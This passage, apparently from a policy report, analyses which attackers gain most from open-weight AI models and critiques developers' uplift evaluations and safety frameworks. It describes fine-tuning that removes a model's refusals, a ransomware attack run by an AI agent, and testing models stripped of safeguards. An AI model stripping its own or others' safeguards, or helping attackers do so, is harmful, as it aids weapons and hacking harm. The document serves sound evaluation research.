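| Hacking defended systems | Skilled staff and money for repeated attempts | Misused closed models | Probably gangs and contractors |
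| Biological weapons | Laboratory skill, materials and secrecy | Published research and closed models | Possibly organised teams with trained staff, but nobody has tested this |

The pattern suggests that open-weight models most help attackers who already have everything else a harm requires. If an attacker needs only the model, people with the least skill and fewest resources gain most. As a harm requires more besides the model, novices drop out because they lack something they need, and the largest gains go to groups with more skill and resources.

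The evidence for the rule is strongest for sexual image abuse, where researchers can count the images and often identify the models. For fraud, propaganda and biological weapons, the last column depends largely on reasoning about what each harm requires. The rule also comes from these cases, so their agreement with it isn't an independent test.

The pattern describes which attackers gain the most from open-weight models, not how much they gain. The size of the gain depends on what they could use instead. In fraud, even those who gain the most probably gain little, because a closed model will write most of the messages. The gain is larger for child abuse images, since offenders have strong reasons to avoid closed models and mainstream companies try to block such requests.

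A harm can also move up the table over time. Undressing websites removed the need to install a model, and hacking agents are removing much of the need to understand networks. If criminals could rent payment routes as easily as novices can use those websites, lone fraudsters might gain as much as organised ones. A ransomware gang's advantage over a beginner therefore depends on how much of the gang's expertise the beginner can buy ready-made.

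## Which attackers do developers test for before releasing weights?

A developer can't take a model's weights back after publishing them, so it has to judge the risk beforehand. Trials with human participants usually recruit beginners. If organised groups with training gain the most from open weights, those trials could miss most of the effect.

In the invented example for biological weapons, a model raised a novice's chance of success from 0.25% to 0.85% and a trained team's from 20% to 28%. If a developer gave 77 novices the model and 77 others only the internet, it should expect less than one success in each group. It would almost certainly find no significant difference, and it would not measure the trained team's gain of eight percentage points.

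### Attackers in the safety frameworks

Many large developers publish safety frameworks that set the capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the High level if it gives novices meaningful help with creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological weapon by itself when connected to laboratory equipment.

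A model might reach neither level if it helped a trained team make a known weapon but novices couldn't use it well enough to do the same. Moderately resourced attackers gain most in this case.

For hacking, OpenAI defines the levels mostly by what the model can do, such as automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to guess who the attacker is, but a model can reach the level without anyone learning whether novices, gangs or states gain most from it. The framework also covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One ransomware gang doubling its income would fall far short of that, though many gangs doing so at once might not.

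Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' frameworks as of April 2026. The table summarises some of them.

| Developer | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts | Mostly defined by task |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; small teams; moderately resourced teams with expert support; well-resourced and well-staffed groups | No attacker described |
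| Meta | People of low or moderate skill, alone or in small cells; highly skilled people; well-resourced groups of them | Compares the model with human expert teams |
| Microsoft | People with some scientific education; experts with doctorates | Low-skilled people up to well-resourced experts |
| Amazon | People who are not experts in the subject | A person with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
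| Nvidia, Cohere, Naver | No attacker described | No attacker described |

Anthropic and Meta come closest to naming moderately resourced attackers, but only for weapons. Zhang reports that in February 2026, even after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Because Opus 4.6 is a closed model, Anthropic can still monitor for such use and ban accounts. A developer with the same doubt about an open-weight model would have to resolve it before release.

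Labels such as "well-resourced" are too vague to help testers much. The coding company Magic was more specific and described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Such details affect how a developer should run a test. For instance, Zhang asks whether an evaluator should give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred, which depends on the attacker's time and money. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts at the 32-step network attack. If that is its true success rate, a tester who allowed only five attempts would see no success 59% of the time.

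Zhang also found that major open-weight developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about. Nvidia, which also releases open weights, has a framework but names no attacker in it. Open-weight developers have therefore explained less than closed-model developers about whom they expect to misuse their models, even though they have less control over misuse after a release.

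### The case for testing only low-skilled people

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, defend the focus on low-skilled people and deliberately exclude everyone else. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, had 527 participants plan imaginary attacks with one type of CBRN weapon (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear). Except in the nuclear group, participants had to have taken at least one college course in a relevant science but not finished a degree in it.

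One group of participants planned with a search engine and another with a model its developer had not yet released. A third group planned with the search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. Gupta and colleagues counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for people planning from scratch and for those revising.

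Only the radiological plans met that standard. The developer then trained the model not to give this kind of help and updated its content filters. In a repeat test, the model no longer crossed the thresholds. A developer of open weights could use the same training, but attackers might undo it, and the developer couldn't make anyone run the filters.

Gupta and colleagues exclude people with no scientific training because they couldn't act on a model's instructions, and people with medium or high skill because they could already plan or carry out an attack without a model. Including the skilled group, they argue, would confuse existing ability with help from the model and inflate the measured effect. They add that most safety frameworks focus on whether a model enables people who posed no credible threat before.

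A comparison group removes existing ability from the result, so the concern about inflated results doesn't fit the study's design. If experts score 60 without a model and 65 with it, their measured gain is five points. If they gain less than beginners because they already know the material, including them would lower the average gain. A single average for beginners and experts would be hard to interpret, but reporting each group separately would fix that.

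Prior knowledge reduces the gain only where the model supplies what the person already knows. A chemist doesn't need help with basic chemistry, but may not know how to avoid police attention. Gupta and colleagues had one panel judge the science and another, whose members had backgrounds such as terrorism research, the military or police work, judge the practical side. In the chemical part of the study, the model improved some practical aspects of plans that people had already written, but not the science. A trained chemist might gain as much from that help as a student.

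The study's historical figures also make it doubtful that skilled attackers already have what they need. Of 89 biological plots in which the plotters apparently intended to release an agent, 23 ended with someone using one, and none caused as many as 100 casualties. These figures don't separate skilled plotters from the rest, but Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and its biological attacks apparently still failed. The biologists in Anthropic's trial of Claude Mythos Preview also gained from using the model, although they already knew a great deal.

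One of the study's results could mean that skilled people would gain more. Graders judged the model's instruction to be at expert level for 69% of the chemical plans, yet the science in those plans was not materially better than in plans made with a search engine. The search engine may have been just as useful, or the participants may have been unable to make full use of the model's answers, in which case better-trained people would get more out of them. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't include such people.

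Gupta and colleagues make a stronger argument about policy. OpenAI's High level concerns novices, so a developer that wants to know whether a model has reached it should test novices. But Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft also name more capable attackers, so this argument doesn't justify testing only novices. Recruiting skilled people would not have been enough to cover moderately resourced attackers in this study, because the scenario for three of the four weapons was a lone attacker with $7,500.

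### How OpenAI imitated a capable attacker

OpenAI assumed a much more capable attacker when it tested gpt-oss before publishing the weights in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, can collect harmful training data and has at least $1 million to spend on computing, but can't train such a model from scratch. This nearly matches the definition of a moderately resourced attacker, though few gangs would spend that much on one model.

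They then modified gpt-oss as such an attacker might. First they rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they trained it to search the web, answer specialist questions and find errors they had planted in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on contests in which players break into a prepared system to find hidden text.

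The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 model by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was also weaker than o3 at hacking, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its High level in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability to what was already available, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

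Wallace and colleagues didn't give rival open models the same harmful training they gave gpt-oss. This made the comparison cautious in one respect, because it probably understated what an attacker could do with the rivals and so overstated how much gpt-oss added.

The comparison with o3 could instead understate the value of open weights to a gang. Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that didn't refuse, to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it. A gang with a false account would usually get less than that, and would leave logs.

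Nobody used the retrained model in these tests, so the tests couldn't show whether a skilled team would gain more from it than a novice would. Wallace and colleagues used the capable attacker partly to estimate the most that a novice could gain, because a novice probably couldn't assemble the training data. A novice might still get the retrained model if someone else made it and posted it online.

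"Below o3" no longer describes the best open models. By August 2026, GLM-5.3 was nearly as good at writing exploits as Mythos Preview, a closed model released a year after o3. Closed models have also improved. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, rated the company's Astra model as the first to reach the Critical level for hacking. The original test may still describe gpt-oss fairly well, since its weights haven't changed, but attackers can now choose much better open models.

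### Reflection's trial with 20 novices

Reflection, which develops open models, did test people before it released the weights of its first model, Beam, in November 2026. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, with no laboratory work and no other source of information.

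An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements, using a scoring system developed with Nemesys Insights. People with Beam scored 0.4 on average and people with K3 scored 6.6. But nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten K3 users scored zero. One K3 user scored 56, and without that person the K3 average would fall to about 1.1.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift directly. But the conclusion holds for the typical participant, who scored zero even with a model and so can't have gained anything on this scale.

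That conclusion is much less certain for the best participants, whose results matter more than the median when millions of people can download a model. The K3 user who scored 56 might have gained a great deal, and Reflection can't tell how common such people are. If one novice in ten could do as well with Beam, there would still be a 35% chance that a group of ten included none of them.

Refusals may also explain some of the difference between the models. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biological requests, while K3 refused no more than 36%. In its account of the novice trial, Reflection doesn't mention removing Beam's refusals first. If refusals held participants back, a copy of Beam altered to remove them would help a novice more than the trial suggests.

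The trial included no trained people, so it couldn't show how much either model would help them. A beginner's plan scoring zero is weak evidence of what a microbiologist and two technicians could do with the same model. Reflection's other biological evidence came from testing the model itself. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models, and the lowest scored 48%. Human experts' reference score was 31% on questions in their own fields. A trained team could use that knowledge more easily than someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

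Reflection rated Beam's risk as Limited for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and loss of human control. This rating means the model neither materially favours attackers over defenders nor materially expands the threat compared with similar open models. The definition doesn't separate novices from gangs or states, so a model could get this rating even if it helped one group a lot, as long as it helped attackers little on average.

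### The rising baseline

Reflection compared Beam with the open models that people could already download, and OpenAI took the same comparison into account for gpt-oss. This is a sensible way to judge a single release decision, because if K3 is already available, people can still use it even if Beam is kept private.

Each new model becomes part of the next developer's baseline, so small increases can add up. Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than five points above the best existing open model, and each release scores four points higher than the last. After ten releases, open models score 40 points higher, and no developer has broken the rule. The best of the models OpenAI compared with gpt-oss are now well behind the leading open models, and gpt-oss is now one of the 12 models in Reflection's baseline.

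A developer could avoid this by also comparing its model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021, which OpenAI's High level uses, or a search engine, which Gupta and colleagues used. A baseline fixed at one point in time shows how much all the progress since that point has helped attackers, while a moving one shows how much a particular release would add. A company deciding about one model mainly needs the moving baseline, but a government deciding whether to limit open releases in general needs both.

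A new model can also be useful to more attackers without scoring higher than existing ones, if it runs on less hardware. Moonshot recommends 64 chips for K3, while a gang would need only eight for GLM-5.2. Beam has 501 billion parameters, so at one byte each it would also fit on an eight-chip server. A small model no more capable than K3 could still offer something new to a gang that can afford only that server. For hacking, Beam probably adds little, because GLM-5.3 already runs on similar hardware. But a developer couldn't establish that by comparing Beam with K3 alone, because K3 isn't a real substitute for a gang without 64 chips.

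Since attackers start from different baselines, a developer could compare its model with a different baseline for each group. For a gang, the baseline might be the best open model that fits on one server. The same release could then add almost nothing for one group and a lot for another, as the claim about moderately resourced attackers predicts.

### A trial that could find the peak

To find out who gains most, a trial would have to include several kinds of attacker and vary the type of access. Hacking is the best place to start, because practice networks already exist and professional security testers can legally play the attackers. The participants could include:

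- beginners working alone with a few hundred dollars;
- skilled testers working alone with the same small budget;
- beginners with enough money to rent a server and buy tools;
- small teams of experienced testers with a server and a larger budget;
- elite teams with their own tools, to stand in for top-tier states.

Comparing the first group with the second would show how gains change with skill when money stays the same, and comparing it with the third would show what money adds. Most existing trials can't separate the effects of skill and money. The groups could be divided further using Zhang's six attributes, which include time and organisation.

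Each group would attempt similar attacks with no AI, with a closed model and with an open one. The closed model's provider should be free to refuse requests, read logs and ban accounts, as it would in real life. People using the open model should have to pay for hardware out of their budget and either remove the model's refusals or find a copy without them. The difference in results between the open and closed models would estimate the marginal uplift from open weights. A developer deciding whether to publish a new model could also compare it with the best open model each group can already run.

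The tests should cover complete attacks. A ransomware exercise, for example, would run from choosing a victim to collecting play money in return for a working key. JadePuffer's agent encrypted a company's records in a real attack but lost the key, so a test that ended with encryption would have counted the attack as a success. The networks also need active defenders, and teams that get caught should lose money so that they have a reason to avoid detection. Some targets should be easy and others hard, because the test can't measure gains if every beginner scores zero, as most did in Reflection's trial, or if every expert gets full marks.

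The researchers should also run each model without a human, which could show whether people at each skill level improve on its work or only slow it down. When Mythos Preview worked alone, its laboratory procedure had about as many critical errors as the procedures biologists wrote with its help. For biology, trained teams could repeat the 2025 laboratory tasks with harmless organisms, which would test the middle group without asking anyone to plan an attack.

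Zhang recommends that evaluators write down their assumptions about the attacker before they begin, as medical researchers do when they publish trial analysis plans. That would stop a developer from testing several groups and then choosing the one with the most reassuring result.

The main obstacle is sample size. If about half of all attempts succeed, a trial needs about 100 participants or teams with each of two kinds of access, or 200 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 20 percentage points within one group. To have the same chance of detecting that one group gains 20 points more than another, it needs about 200 in each of the four combinations of group and access, or 800 in total. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 usable participants, even though they weren't looking for experts. Experienced hackers would probably be harder to recruit.

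Researchers could use fewer teams if each team attempted several attacks with different kinds of access, and if they scored how far each attack got instead of only whether it succeeded. Comparing each team with itself removes much of the variation between people. Because teams learn as they go, the order should be random, and no team should attack the same network twice.
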